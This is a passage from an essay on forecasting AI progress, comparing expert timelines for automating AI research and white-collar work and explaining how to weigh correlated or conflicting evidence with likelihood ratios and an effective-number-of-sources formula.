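A 4% chance means odds of 1 to 24, so reaching even odds requires a likelihood ratio of at least 24, meaning the evidence must be at least 24 times as probable under a large speed-up as under a smaller one. METR's public estimate may not be that strong, given its wide range. Alternatively, the old model may have been badly wrong and 4% too low to begin with. Lifland and colleagues explored several possible faults in the model without reaching a firm conclusion.

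A much larger panel-based forecast came out in June. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

The difference in targets explains only a little of the gap between the forecasts. Automating AI research is a narrower task than outperforming professionals in every office job, so it should come first. But Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That target is broadly similar to the panel's, yet the two forecasts are still about 20 years apart.

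The dates of the forecasts explain a little more. The panel answered in April and May, before the Navier–Stokes result, METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss data. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines at the AI Futures Project, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. He now expects one in 2027. The others at the project had forecast later dates and changed them by more. If the panel reacted about as strongly as Kokotajlo, its medians would still be in the 2040s.

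Most of the gap must therefore come from how the forecasters interpret evidence. Lifland and colleagues expect faster AI research to speed up research further, and they exclude a deliberate slowdown. Panelists could allow for regulation, and they may have doubted that progress on well-specified tasks carries over to every profession. One forecast also comes from a handful of colleagues, while the other is the middle of a panel's forecasts. Neither group has a record of accurate forecasts over 20 years that would justify adopting its date.

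### Sources that share their errors

Adding more evidence helps only to the extent that the new source makes different mistakes. For n equally reliable sources whose errors all have a correlation of ρ with each other, the effective number of independent sources is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is another form of the earlier formula for averaging several forecasts. With three charts and a correlation of 0.8, it gives 3/2.6, or about 1.2 independent sources. A fourth chart of the same kind hardly changes this, and no number of them can raise the total above 1.25. One equally reliable source with unrelated errors would raise it from 1.2 to 2.2.

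Treating the charts as independent can make a forecaster far too confident. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that progress has permanently sped up, and each of three charts is three times as probable if it has as if it hasn't. If the charts were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be 27 and the chance would rise to 87%. If they are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent charts, the ratio is about 3.5 and the chance rises to 47%.

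In the formula, ρ is the correlation between the sources' errors, not between their scores. Epoch AI found that progress on both the ECI and METR's time horizon sped up in 2024. They could agree because both are accurate, or because both give too much weight to programming. The best estimate of ρ comes from how often the sources have erred in the same direction before. Without that record, forecasters can check whether the sources use the same tasks, models or companies, and try both a high and a low value of ρ.

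It also helps to trace each claim back to its data. METR's assessment of Anthropic, Cotra's article about it, the press coverage and the AI Futures update rely mostly on the same evidence, so they are not four independent sources. OpenAI's loss data are more independent because they come from another company and a different kind of test. Even so, METR analyzed both sets of data, and both companies may have benefited from the same new chips.

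### What to do when sources disagree

Some disagreements between sources disappear once the forecaster checks what each one measures. OpenAI's loss was almost flat from 2023 to 2025 while its benchmark scores rose quickly. Both records were right, because the gains came from later stages of training. In October, Google concluded that AI had not significantly sped up its research from end to end. That is compatible with METR's finding, since the two concern different companies.

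If the sources measure the same thing, the one closest to the question should get the most weight. Field trials and usage records, even with small samples, are better evidence about next year's office work than a time horizon is. But few sources are likely to predict the next METR result better than the benchmark trend. For something AI can't do at all yet, an argument like Erdil's may be the only guide, and the forecast range should stay wide. Several sources with the same origin should not outweigh one with a different origin just because there are more of them.

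The forecaster can then use future scores to test the remaining explanations. If Anthropic's speed-up was a one-off jump, the AECI should rise by seven or eight points in the six months after October 2026. It should rise by about 14 points if the faster pace lasts, and by more if progress is feeding on itself. A rise of about 14 points would not show whether AI or reinforcement learning caused the speed-up. Settling that would also require data on how the company's researchers spend their time.

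Until such results arrive, averaging the dates is a mistake. The midpoint of 2027 and 2050 is late 2038, which is not especially likely under either forecast. It is better to keep both explanations, give each a probability and work out what each implies for the decision at hand. Evidence that outsiders can't inspect may change those probabilities, but a forecaster should say how much of the change depends on trusting the people who saw it.
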